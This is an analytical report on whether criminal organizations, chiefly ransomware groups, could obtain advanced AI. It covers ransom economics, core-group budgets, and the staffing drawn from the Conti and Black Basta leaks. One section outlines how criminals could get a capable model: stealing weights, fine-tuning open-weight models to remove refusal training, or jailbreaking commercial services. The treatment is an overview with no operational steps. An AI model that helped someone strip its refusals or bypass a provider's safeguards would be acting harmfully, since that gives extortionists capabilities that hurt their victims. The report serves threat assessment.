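# Can criminal organizations build or acquire advanced AI?

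## Which criminal groups and which kinds of AI are in question?

Advanced AI models can write text and computer code, look for flaws in software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies build them at great expense. A criminal group could use one for fraud, hacking or extortion. Whether a group can obtain one depends partly on its money and people and partly on the model, since developers keep some models on guarded servers and publish others for anyone to download.

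The groups in question work for profit, and the best evidence about them comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals extort victims by encrypting their data, stealing it and threatening to publish it, or both. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 (*The evolving threat landscape*, 2026). Many of those brands share people and code, so the number of distinct groups is probably lower.

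### Who does what in a ransomware attack

Most attacks go through ransomware-as-a-service. A core group builds the software and runs the infrastructure, and separate attackers, called affiliates, use it against victims and share the ransom with the core group. In *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) say the service usually includes a web portal where each affiliate generates its own copy of the ransomware, a chat system for negotiating, and a leak site where the attackers publish the data of victims who refuse to pay. Europol reports that some core groups now add AI functions to attract affiliates.

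Affiliates keep most of each ransom payment because they do most of the work. According to the NCSC and NCA, core groups used to take about 45%, until competition pushed their share down. Qilin, a dominant ransomware group in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80% to 85%.

Many affiliates buy access to a network instead of breaking in themselves. The sellers, called initial access brokers, collect stolen passwords in bulk or scan the internet for vulnerable machines. They pick out the businesses, test that the access works, and look up each company's size before setting a price. In 2023 the NCSC and NCA said access sold for thousands of dollars. By 2025 the average asking price was about $671, according to the security training organization SANS. Some brokers also take a share of the ransom. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who sold access to the Yanluowang ransomware group, charged $1,000 in advance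 and generally 15% to 20% of the proceeds (Hollingworth, 2025, *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court*). He earned about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms totaling $1.55 million.

Launderers then have to turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money. They split payments into small pieces, mix them with other people's coins, move them between blockchains and cash out through exchanges that do little to check their customers. Europol says one mixing service, Cryptomixer, handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin before police closed it in November 2025, though not all of that came from ransomware.

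Some groups keep more of the operation in-house. Conti, a large Russian-speaking group that broke up in 2022, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission and kept most of the profit within its core group. Cl0p writes its own malware and carries out its own attacks. Beginners can buy code instead. The NCSC and NCA found the source code of Dharma, a ransomware family, on sale for as little as $2,000.

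This division of labor matters for AI because nobody in the chain has to be good at everything. If one supplier worked out how to obtain a capable model, it could rent the model to many affiliates, much as core groups rent out ransomware, and spread the cost across them. Criminals' access to advanced AI therefore depends more on what the best-placed supplier can do than on what the average affiliate can.

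### One ransom, from break-in to payout

In May 2023 three Americans used ransomware from a core group called BlackCat, or ALPHV, to attack a medical device company. All three worked in cybersecurity. Ryan Goldberg managed responses to hacking incidents at one firm, while Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at another that negotiates with ransomware groups on behalf of victims.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts that Martino agreed with prosecutors, Martino obtained an affiliate account on BlackCat's platform and shared it with Goldberg and Martin. Goldberg then got into victims' networks, Martin stole the data and encrypted the machines, and Martino handled negotiations and laundering, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* (2026). BlackCat's usual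 ransom note sent victims to a private page with a chat window. The men demanded $1.38 million, and the company paid cryptocurrency worth about $1,274,000 for a decryption key and a promise that its data would stay off the internet.

BlackCat's administrator was due 20%, or roughly $255,000, for supplying the software and the platform. The men split the remaining amount, about $1.02 million, three ways and laundered it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026). Equal shares would have been about $340,000 each, but Goldberg reportedly told the FBI that he earned $200,000 (CyberScoop, *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat to commit string of ransomware*, 2025). Laundering costs, an uneven split or Goldberg understating his earnings could each explain the gap.

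The trio also attacked a drug company, a doctor's office, an engineering firm and a drone maker that year. They demanded $5 million from the doctor's office, but none of the four paid. One of the trio's five victims paid, which fits the NCSC and NCA's remark that few victims do.

While negotiating for his employer's clients, Martino was also secretly selling their insurance limits and bargaining positions to the BlackCat attackers. Five of those clients paid ransoms totaling about $75 million. Investigators later seized about $10 million in assets from him, and a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026). Ransomware attackers will pay an insider who has something they can use, and that insider could be an employee of an AI company.

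### Why ransomware groups are the test case

A lone offender has no staff and only personal savings, so the realistic options are subscribing to an AI service or downloading a free model. At the other extreme, state agencies can spend for years without earning anything back, and their own police will not arrest them. North Korea's hackers are harder to classify because they steal for money but work for a government that trains and protects them. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea. The theft is evidence of what state-backed hackers can do, but only weak evidence about a gang that has to fund itself.

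Criminal groups are not always clearly separate from states. Europol describes governments using criminals as proxies for disruptive attacks, sometimes without the criminals' knowledge and sometimes in exchange for protection from prosecution. The NCA judged in 2023 that the Russian state mostly just tolerated the Russian-language groups. If an intelligence service gave a gang a stolen model, the service's choices would explain the gang's access much more than the gang's own means would.

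Ransomware groups fall between the lone offender and the state, and they leave unusually good records because Bitcoin payments are recorded on a public ledger. In May 2021, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid about 75 bitcoins to a group called DarkSide. Investigators followed the money from address to address and seized 63.7 bitcoins, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2021). That is about 85% of the payment, and the NCSC and NCA identify the seized funds as the affiliate's. The FBI confirmed Volkov's identity in much the same way, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks* (2025).

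Leaks by insiders and rivals have added to the record. They exposed Conti's internal chats in 2022, then the chats of another group, Black Basta, and LockBit's negotiations with victims in 2025. Few other criminal trades have leaked archives on this scale, and fraud, which Europol calls the fastest-growing area of organized crime, is not one of them.

The evidence underrepresents closed groups such as Cl0p, though, because they buy fewer criminal services and so appear less often in leaked or seized data. These groups are also more sophisticated, and plausibly the most able to do something ambitious with AI.

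### What a model is, and what it takes to run one

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out more or less random. Training sets them. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. If the fragment that really came next received probability *p*, the error is

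*L* = −log *p*,

which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* shrinks. For each weight *w*, calculus then gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the program moves the weight a little that way:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments on thousands of specialized chips. Later stages use example answers and scored tasks to turn the result into a useful assistant, or into an agent: a model set up to take actions in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. One of these later stages, refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

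All of that work produces a file of weights, and whoever has the file can run and alter the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and offers only a service, so every request passes through those servers, where the developer can log it, block it or suspend the account behind it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of data. The arithmetic is the same as in the original training, but fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction as much because it starts with a model that already works. It is good at changing how a model behaves, such as its tone or its willingness to answer, but much worse at making a weak model strong, since most of the ability comes from the original training. Refusing is a behavior, so anyone with the weights can try to train it away to produce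 an uncensored model.

Running a model is far cheaper than training one, but a large model still needs powerful hardware because its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces the model's quality somewhat and shrinks it to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single professional graphics card. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, about the memory of a server with eight top-end data-center chips. Cloud companies rent such servers by the hour, so a group doesn't have to own one, but it does have to get past the company's identity and payment checks.

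### Four routes to a capable model

A criminal group could get a capable model in four ways, and each leans on a different resource.

- Train one. This takes money above all, mostly for chips, and then experts who know how to run a large training project. The group would own a model that never had refusal training and that no company could switch off. How good it was would depend on the budget.
- Steal the weights of a closed model. Here the scarce resource is intrusion skill, or an insider willing to help. A thief could end up with one of the best models in existence, but would still need hardware to run it, and the stolen copy would age while the developer moved on.
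- Modify an open-weight model. The download is free, so the main need is hardware, plus some skill at fine-tuning. A group without that skill can use an uncensored model that somebody else has made. The price is time, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.
- Use someone else's service. This takes accounts, whether the group opens them itself, steals them from paying customers or buys them from a reseller. The model may be fully up to date. But it will refuse some requests unless the user finds a jailbreak (an input that gets around the refusal training), and the provider can close the account at any time.

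The routes can overlap. For example, a group could use distillation, which means training its own open-weight model on answers collected from a stronger model through a commercial service.

Criminals already use the last two routes. Europol reports that sellers on the dark web offer language models they have built or adapted to work without the safeguards of commercial products. It adds that malware samples and fraud guides can be used to tailor a model to criminal work, and that fraud networks frequently rely on jailbroken public models. This evidence does not establish how capable these models are.

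### How advanced is advanced enough?

For a criminal group, an AI model is advanced enough to matter if, when the group gets it, it can do work that would otherwise require a skilled person or that the group could not do at all. "Advanced" usually means close to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given time, but that standard is wrong or at least incomplete here, because a model some months behind the best may easily do such work. Each route to building or acquiring a model should therefore be judged by what the group would get and when.

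How much a delay hurts criminals depends on the task. A scam message written by last year's model is about as useful as one written by this year's. Finding flaws in software is different, because defenders with a newer model may find and fix the same flaw first. Even then, the fix only helps once people install it. In 2023, months after Microsoft released a patch for its Exchange email servers, it was still missing from about a tenth of the servers tracked by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. That was about 700 machines, according to the NCSC and NCA. Criminals usually had working attack code for a newly patched flaw within a week.

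In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that the supply of poorly defended victims is effectively unlimited, so access to victims doesn't limit ransomware income. When Cl0p used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims, there were signs that the group struggled to manage them all. If they are right, a model that breaks into networks slightly better adds little, and an older model that sorts stolen files or handles negotiations might be worth more. But the argument assumes that victims will stay as exposed as they are now. If defenders start using frontier models to fix easily exploited weaknesses, having an older model would put a group at a much greater disadvantage.

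## How much money can criminal groups spend?

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive of the four routes to getting a capable one. A ransomware group's budget for any of them depends on how much victims pay, how much of that reaches the group, and what remains after it pays affiliates, launderers and staff. Public ledgers and court records allow rough estimates of these amounts, but there is much less evidence about richer criminals, such as scam networks and drug cartels.

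### What victims pay

The most widely used totals for ransomware payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts payments at just over $820 million in 2025 and $892 million in 2024. Payments peaked at about $1.2 billion in 2023.

These figures grow as investigators identify more payments. Chainalysis raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and it expects its 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million. This weakens its headline finding that payments fell by 8% in 2025, which compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first estimates were $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, so payments were probably about flat. If the 2025 figure also rises by 24%, it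 will end up just over $1 billion.

Ransomware attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. The drop of more than half in one year is probably exaggerated. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some groups repost old victims or copy names from other groups' leak sites. These extra names make the share who pay look smaller. But companies that deal with victims directly also report low rates. Verizon found that 69% of the ransomware victims in its 2026 data refused to pay, and in the third quarter of 2026 fewer than 21% paid in cases that the security firm GuidePoint negotiated, according to Trent (2026), *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created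 a Market That Will Not Stop*.

The size of a typical ransom payment is less clear, though it matters less to a group's budget than the total. Chainalysis reports that the median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a U.S. Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, gives a median of $155,257 for 2024. The two sources probably cover different victims, since a search of the ledger can find small payments that no bank reports. Small payments could also explain why Chainalysis's median more than quadrupled while its total stayed flat, because the disappearance of many of them would raise the median sharply but barely change the total.

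No comparable payment total exists for 2026 yet. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256 victims on leak sites in the first half of the year, up 32%, but relied on Chainalysis's 2025 figures for revenue.

### How tracing works and what it misses

Chainalysis estimates how much a criminal group has received by tracing its cryptocurrency addresses, which work like account numbers. It starts with addresses it knows attackers have used. According to SANS, it gets these from ransom notes, dark web posts and firms that help victims respond to attacks. Analysts then search the public ledger for other addresses under the same control. For example, if a single Bitcoin transaction spends coins from five addresses, whoever made it normally held the keys to all five, so analysts who know one address can identify the other four. They then add up what outsiders sent to the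 group's addresses, leaving out transfers between them.

The method fails when analysts never find a first address, which may happen when a victim pays and tells nobody. Tracing firms also leave out addresses they are unsure about, because their evidence has to stand up in court. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) describes an academic test of Chainalysis's data on three known criminal services. False positives were below 0.2% for each service, but the company had identified only 25% of the sampled addresses belonging to BestMixer, a service for disguising payments, compared with 79% and 95% for two dark web markets. We can't use these rates to estimate how much to add to the ransomware total, because they are shares of addresses, not dollars, and none of the three services was a ransomware group.

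FinCEN compiles banks' reports separately, so they provide a partial check on Chainalysis's totals. They show ransom payments of about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, somewhat below those totals. But the reports come mainly from American institutions, and only about half of the victims on leak sites are in the United States, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). If Americans paid half of all ransoms, the world total for 2024 would have been nearly $1.5 billion. That is probably too high, since American victims may well pay more than others and FinCEN's figures include some attempted payments.

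Another possible gap is Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who paid whom. In FinCEN's data it accounts for about $26 million, against $2 billion in Bitcoin, so it doesn't seem to hide much ransom money. The true total could be up to twice what Chainalysis reports. It is unlikely to be ten times that figure, because most ransoms would then have to go undetected both by the banks and on the ledger.

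### How the money divides

A few groups collect most of the ransom money. FinCEN found 267 ransomware variants, or brands, in reports covering 2022 to 2024, and the top ten took about $1.5 billion of roughly $2.1 billion. BlackCat took the most, about $395 million, followed by LockBit with $252 million. BlackCat's share was about 19%, or about 16% if the total was nearer $2.5 billion, the sum of FinCEN's separate yearly figures. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) also found that a few organized gangs dominated the business.

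The other 257 brands averaged around $1 million a year each, before paying affiliates. Most ransomware brands are therefore too poor for the more expensive routes to AI, which leaves only the top ten or so as candidates.

More recent evidence also points to concentration. Check Point Research found that the ten busiest groups accounted for 71% of the victims listed on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, up from 57% in the third quarter of 2025. Qilin listed 338 of that quarter's 2,122 victims, or 16%. But leak sites mainly list victims who haven't paid, so a group's share of the listings is only a rough guide to its share of the money.

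The best recent figure for a single group is the FBI's (2025) estimate that Akira took in about $244 million between March 2023 and late September 2025, an average of $94 million a year. According to the trade publication SC Media, Cl0p has extorted more than $500 million since 2021, or very roughly $100 million a year.

When a group works through affiliates, its core keeps only a small part of each ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that LockBit's developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, typically received 20%, similar to the cuts BlackCat and Qilin take. The Gentlemen, a group that appeared in mid-2025, advertises a cut of only 10% to attract affiliates, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). Leaked screenshots show that one of its victims paid $190,000, of which the operator would receive $19,000 at that rate. Sums of this size evidently matter to the people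 involved, since The Gentlemen's founder, once a Qilin affiliate, left Qilin after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission.

### A worked budget

The amount that a core group could spend in a year is roughly

*B* = *R* · *s* · *k* · (1 − *c*),

where *R* is what all victims pay, *s* is the group's share of that, *k* is the part the core group keeps after paying affiliates, and *c* is the fraction of the core's income that goes on laundering and payroll.

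A group with 10% of the $820 million that Chainalysis traced for 2025 would collect $82 million, a little less than Akira's yearly average. If the core kept 20%, it would have $16.4 million. Spending 30% of that on laundering and payroll would leave about $11.5 million.

The 30% cost figure is an assumption and the weakest number in the calculation. Payroll in particular varies a lot. Conti paid most of its attackers a salary, while a core group of a few programmers has a small payroll. The example group would have $14.8 million left if its costs were 10%, and $6.6 million if they were 60%.

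The table keeps costs at 30% and changes the other numbers.

| Case | Ransoms per year | Core group's share | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example group | $82 million | 20% | $11.5 million |
| Example group on The Gentlemen's terms | $82 million | 10% | $5.7 million |
| Akira's average, 2023–2025 | $94 million | 20% (assumed) | $13 million |
| BlackCat's average, 2022–2024 | $132 million | 20% | $18 million |
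| Average brand outside the top ten | $1 million | 20% | $0.14 million |
| Cl0p, without affiliates | $100 million | 100% | $70 million |

Cl0p stands out because it has no affiliates to pay. Its $70 million figure is probably too high, because a closed group must still count pay for the people who carry out its attacks as a cost. If costs took 60%, Cl0p would have $40 million left, still more than twice BlackCat's figure.

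The LockBit row is a check on the others. Khoroshev allegedly received at least $100 million between LockBit's start in September 2019 and the charges against him in May 2024, or about $21 million a year before costs. This is in line with the $16 million a year that the example group's core receives and the $26 million that BlackCat's core would have received.

Undercounting could change all of these results, but by a limited amount. If Chainalysis found only half of all payments, the example group would have $23 million to spend instead of $11.5 million. To have $100 million a year left over, a core group that keeps 20% of ransoms and spends 30% of its share on costs would need to collect $714 million in ransoms. That is 87% of everything Chainalysis traced for 2025, and even $100 million would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

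### Richer criminals

Other criminals handle far more money, but the largest published figures are a poor guide to what any one group could spend. Chainalysis's *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) reports that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. Sanctions evasion accounts for most of the increase over 2024. *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%* (Kim, 2026) reports that $93 billion moved through a single Russian digital token, A7A5. Much of that money belongs to banks and trading companies in sanctioned countries rather than to gangs.

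Online scams are a better comparison. Scammers received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and possibly more than $17 billion, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. The lower figure is 17 times the ransomware total. Nobody publishes reliable figures for how much of this each network receives. A network with 5% of the $14 billion would receive $700 million. If it could spend a tenth of that on technology, it would have $70 million, as much as the generous estimate for Cl0p.

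In October 2025, U.S. prosecutors moved to seize about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth roughly $15 billion, from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. They accuse him of running compounds where captive workers defrauded people online. The sum is about 18 times what all ransomware groups together received in 2025, but it was a stockpile rather than a year's income, and bitcoin's price had risen severalfold since 2020. The U.S. government already held the coins when it announced the case, so Chen could no longer spend them. Even so, a criminal organization with a few billion dollars in reserve could consider projects that no ransomware group could pay for.

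Published totals for laundering networks count the money that passes through them, not the fees they keep. *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. If those networks kept a fee of 5%, which is only a guess, they earned about $800 million in total before costs. The amount they handled is also uncertain. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites a TRM Labs estimate of more than $100 billion for the Chinese networks.

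According to the same advisory, these networks have moved billions of dollars for Mexican drug cartels. Estimates of the cartels' yearly revenue range from several billion dollars to tens of billions. Tracing cryptocurrency can't narrow the range much, because drug dealers earn cash, which looks like any other deposit once it is converted into cryptocurrency. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) therefore leaves most drug money out of its totals. A large cartel could almost certainly outspend every ransomware group. But it lacks an existing hacking business that a better model would improve, though it could hire people who have one.

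North Korea's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Kim. That is more than twice what all ransomware groups received, but the money belongs to a state, which would have to divide it between AI and its weapons programs.

### How much would go on technology?

Ransomware groups' known spending on technology is small compared with their earnings. In early 2021 Cl0p stole data from organizations that used Accellion's file-transfer software by exploiting a flaw that Accellion didn't know about. The code to exploit the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter of the 100 or more victims paid and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars. The code therefore cost roughly 1% of the proceeds.

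Spending on access to networks is similarly low. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to initial access brokers in 2025. That is less than 2% of what ransomware groups took in, and not all of the payments came from those groups. By early 2026, access to a network cost $439 on average. As for hardware, the leaked chats of The Gentlemen describe a machine that one member set up for guessing passwords, with a single top-end gaming graphics card, which costs thousands of dollars.

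Groups may spend little because cheap methods still work. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) warned senior partners at American law firms that several groups were emailing and phoning them directly to trick them into giving up data. The attackers used no sophisticated hacking, yet Coveware expected them to hit most of the country's 100 largest firms.

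Commissions also weaken a core group's incentive to invest in AI. Suppose an AI tool raised the share of victims who pay from 28% to 30% without changing the average payment. The example group would collect $5.9 million more per year, but its core would receive $1.2 million of that, so the tool would be worth at most $1.2 million a year to the core. A closed group such as Cl0p would keep the whole gain from a similar improvement, so it has a stronger incentive to develop or buy AI.

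However, a tool could be worth much more to a core group if it attracted affiliates. Cutting the commission from 20% to 10%, to match The Gentlemen, would cost the example group's core $8.2 million a year. If affiliates stayed at 20% because of good AI tools, the core could spend up to that amount on the tools and still earn more than it would by cutting its commission. Some groups already compete this way. DragonForce offers a service that searches large collections of stolen files for the most valuable material to use in extortion, according to Check Point Research.

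Long projects are harder to justify, because a group can't count on lasting long enough to benefit. Police disrupted BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit two months later, and fourteen groups that posted victims in the last quarter of 2025 posted none in the next quarter. A gang also can't sell shares or get a bank loan, so its leaders would have to pay for a large AI project themselves. Khoroshev's alleged $100 million is a large sum by ransomware standards, but spending it on one project would have used up almost five years of his income.

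## Whom do ransomware groups employ, and how are they run?

A group with millions of dollars to spend on AI also needs people who can build a working system. Chats leaked from Conti in 2022 and Black Basta in 2025 are the best evidence of whom large ransomware groups hire, what they pay and why people leave.

### Who worked for Conti

On February 25, 2022, Conti declared its full support for the Russian government, which had just invaded Ukraine. Two days later someone, allegedly a Ukrainian security researcher, began publishing the group's internal chats. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) counts 168,740 messages among 450 accounts in the main archive, which runs from June 2020 to March 2022. Some people may have used more than one account, and about ten weeks of messages are missing.

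Conti's departments resembled those of a small software company, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Coders wrote the malware, testers checked whether antivirus programs caught it, and reverse engineers took apart other people's software. Administrators maintained the servers, hackers broke into victims' networks, and a human resources department constantly interviewed candidates. Each department had its own budget.

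On July 18, 2021, a manager known as Mango told Conti's leader, Stern, that the group employed 62 people, mostly low-level coders and testers. By July 30, Mango's count was 87. In May, Stern had wanted to hire 100 more people, most of them for the hacking teams. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) puts the July figure at more than 100 people, on a monthly payroll of $164,800. The counts may cover different parts of the organization, since README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* describes the 62 as one of five or six teams.

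Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. When Conti advertised a salary of $2,000 on crime forums, readers commented that it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango replied that good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of the chats, reproduces one of his budgets, which lists 81 people at an average of about $1,800 a month. The budget includes a six-person "research team" that cost $12,500 a month, or about $2,100 each.

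Conti found many of these people through ordinary Russian job sites. Rather than post its developer vacancies there, it bought software that gave it unauthorized access to a job site's résumé database and emailed candidates directly, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). Recruiters removed each candidate's name before a technical manager saw the résumé. They also approached people who had answered a job advertisement from REvil, a rival group, and Stern offered coders a bonus for bringing in friends.

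Some of the staff didn't know they were working for criminals. A programmer who called himself Zulas probably wrote the server software for Trickbot, malware that Conti used to get into networks. He mentioned his real name at work. He had no idea what the software did, so his manager told him it was for analyzing advertising. Stern explained to a colleague how the group kept such people once they found out. A coder would work on one module without seeing the whole project, and when he understood what it was, Conti would offer him a raise. By then he would have worked for a long time without getting into trouble, and Stern thought that only moral objections would make him leave.

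Even so, turnover was high. Low-level employees burned out on repetitive work, and Krebs on Security reports that Conti repeatedly fired many people as a precaution after breaches of its own security. Cornell and colleagues found that the busiest accounts in the message traffic were active throughout each phase of the group's life, while less active ones kept appearing and dropping out.

Conti's administration was often poor. Someone forgot to pay for an internet domain, so the group probably lost control of infected machines. Servers and subscriptions came up for renewal when the fund that paid for them was empty. In mid-January 2022 Stern went silent, and employees began reporting problems with their salaries. A few days before the leak, a manager told everyone to take two or three months off. Lapses like these would badly disrupt an AI project that depends on rented hardware.

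### What Conti earned and spent

*Money Over Morals* starts with 666 Bitcoin addresses that Conti's members had posted in the chats. The researchers read the ten messages before and after each address and labeled the address as a salary, a reimbursement, a ransom and so on. To test the method, three of them labeled the same sample of 100 posts, and their agreement was substantial (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

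Few ransom addresses appeared in the chats, because victims paid through a separate website. The researchers therefore traced the money backward. They noticed that 17 of 32 known Conti ransom addresses had immediately divided the payment between two wallets by an exact percentage, most often with 20% going to Conti. They then searched for other addresses that met three conditions:

- Money had flowed from the address, directly or through others, to an address in the leak.
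- The payment had split at an exact multiple of 5%.
- More than 99% of the money had come from a low-risk exchange, or from one large unidentified group of addresses that had funded many known ransoms.

The search found 75 addresses that had received $83.9 million, some of which went to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor. Conti's share, together with the ransoms already known, came to $77.9 million, against expenses of $31.2 million.

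The comparison makes Conti look more profitable than it was, because the $77.9 million includes money that went to affiliates. If Conti had kept only 20% of it, it would have received $15.6 million, half of what it spent. To cover its spending, Conti must have collected more ransoms than the researchers found, kept a larger share, or used money left over from Ryuk. All three are likely, because Chainalysis put Conti's ransoms at $180 million for 2021 alone, almost half of the known ransom addresses showed no split with affiliates, and the researchers saw Ryuk's money being spent on Conti's operations.

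Salaries made up at least $21.9 million of the expenses, and reimbursements for things like servers and software made up at least $3.8 million. Another $5.4 million went to addresses used for both. Salaries averaged about $1.1 million a month, far above Mango's payroll. Several teams of similar size or large payments to managers could explain the difference. The researchers traced $1.2 million to one manager, Tramp. Conti spent much more on people than on technology, so it would have had more to gain from AI that replaced staff than from AI that cut its other bills.

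### Black Basta's quarrels and collapse

Tramp later led Black Basta, where he also used the name GG. On February 11, 2025, an anonymous Telegram user called ExploitWhispers published about 200,000 of the group's messages, dating from September 2023 to September 2024. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* treats the group as a rebranded Conti and describes much the same division of labor, with coders, negotiators, spammers and people who phoned victims. Some members worked in two Moscow offices, which they could not leave without telling a supervisor or asking GG. Members also used ChatGPT for some writing and coding.

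ExploitWhispers accused GG of putting his own profits ahead of the group, and said some members had taken ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* reports that an analyst at the security company Prodaft agreed that conflicts over money had made the group less stable. ExploitWhispers' other claims deserve some caution. For example, the stated reason for the leak was that Black Basta had attacked Russian banks, but neither Trellix nor Intel 471, another security company, could find evidence of such attacks.

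Members also disagreed about targets. In May 2024 Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital chain, and disrupted patient care. A negotiator called Tinker feared that a death would lead the authorities to treat the attack as terrorism. He suggested giving Ascension the decryption key for free and demanding a ransom only for the stolen data. A researcher quoted in SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* concluded that the group deleted the data without receiving anything. According to Trellix, the key didn't work properly and the group put the case on hold.

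After the attack, GG decided that Black Basta needed a new name. He asked an outside developer, Mecor, to write new ransomware and told him to keep it secret from YY, who had written Black Basta's existing ransomware. The group last listed a victim on January 11, 2025, a month before the leak, and some members moved to a group called Cactus. Black Basta was therefore already collapsing when the leak exposed its methods and wallets, which made a comeback harder.

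### Protection by the Russian state

In June 2024 police in Armenia detained the man whom ExploitWhispers identified as GG, and he escaped from court two days later. GG sent no messages between June 20 and July 3. When he returned, he told a colleague that he had asked Russian authorities for a "green corridor" and that they had flown in to get him out. The gap in his messages and an Armenian news report are evidence of the arrest and escape. The story of Russian help is GG's own account, and he had a reason to seem well connected.

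GG's protection had limits. A few months earlier, Tinker had warned him that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was looking for him because of an attack linked to Black Basta. GG answered that his group didn't attack "friendly countries". An Intel 471 analyst told Communications of the ACM that the Russian state also expects criminals to help its intelligence agencies on request.

An arrangement like this would help with a long AI project, since a group with offices and little fear of local police can keep a team together. But officials who can withdraw their protection at any time could demand a copy of whatever the team built.

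### Smaller groups and longer projects

In the third quarter of 2025, Check Point Research counted 85 active ransomware and extortion groups, then a record. Quinn's *Ransomware Gangs Splinter Over Q3'25 as RaaS Model Fades* reports that 47 of them listed fewer than ten victims each. The biggest groups soon regained much of their share of victims, but small ones kept forming. Positive Technologies' *Ransomware ecosystem in Q1 2026* (2026) reports 21 new names in early 2026, most of them with fewer than ten victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports 93 active groups in the second quarter, though the top ten still accounted for well over half of reported attacks.

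A leading ransomware group can now be very small. The Gentlemen ranked third by listed victims in early 2026, yet its leaked chats contain only nine active accounts. The leak is partial, so the group probably has more members, but its administrator writes the ransomware, runs the servers, pays people, picks targets and takes part in attacks himself. Check Point Research reports that he built the group's control panel in three days with AI help.

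A group like this would struggle to spare anyone for a long project. At Black Basta, which was larger, GG complained that the Pikabot malware had taken a year to develop because its programmer, Mecor, wasn't as good as the author of the malware it replaced. YY had been working for two years on a tool for controlling hacked machines. In a nine-person group, a similar project could occupy a ninth of the workforce, perhaps the one person who keeps everything else running.

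Brands are a poor measure of how long criminals work together, though. Tramp led people in both Conti and Black Basta, and said he had used the same hosting provider for 15 years. Similar usernames suggest that at least seven LockBit members stayed on after police disrupted the group in 2024, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025). A long AI project could survive a change of name if a few people who trusted each other ran it and paid for it themselves.

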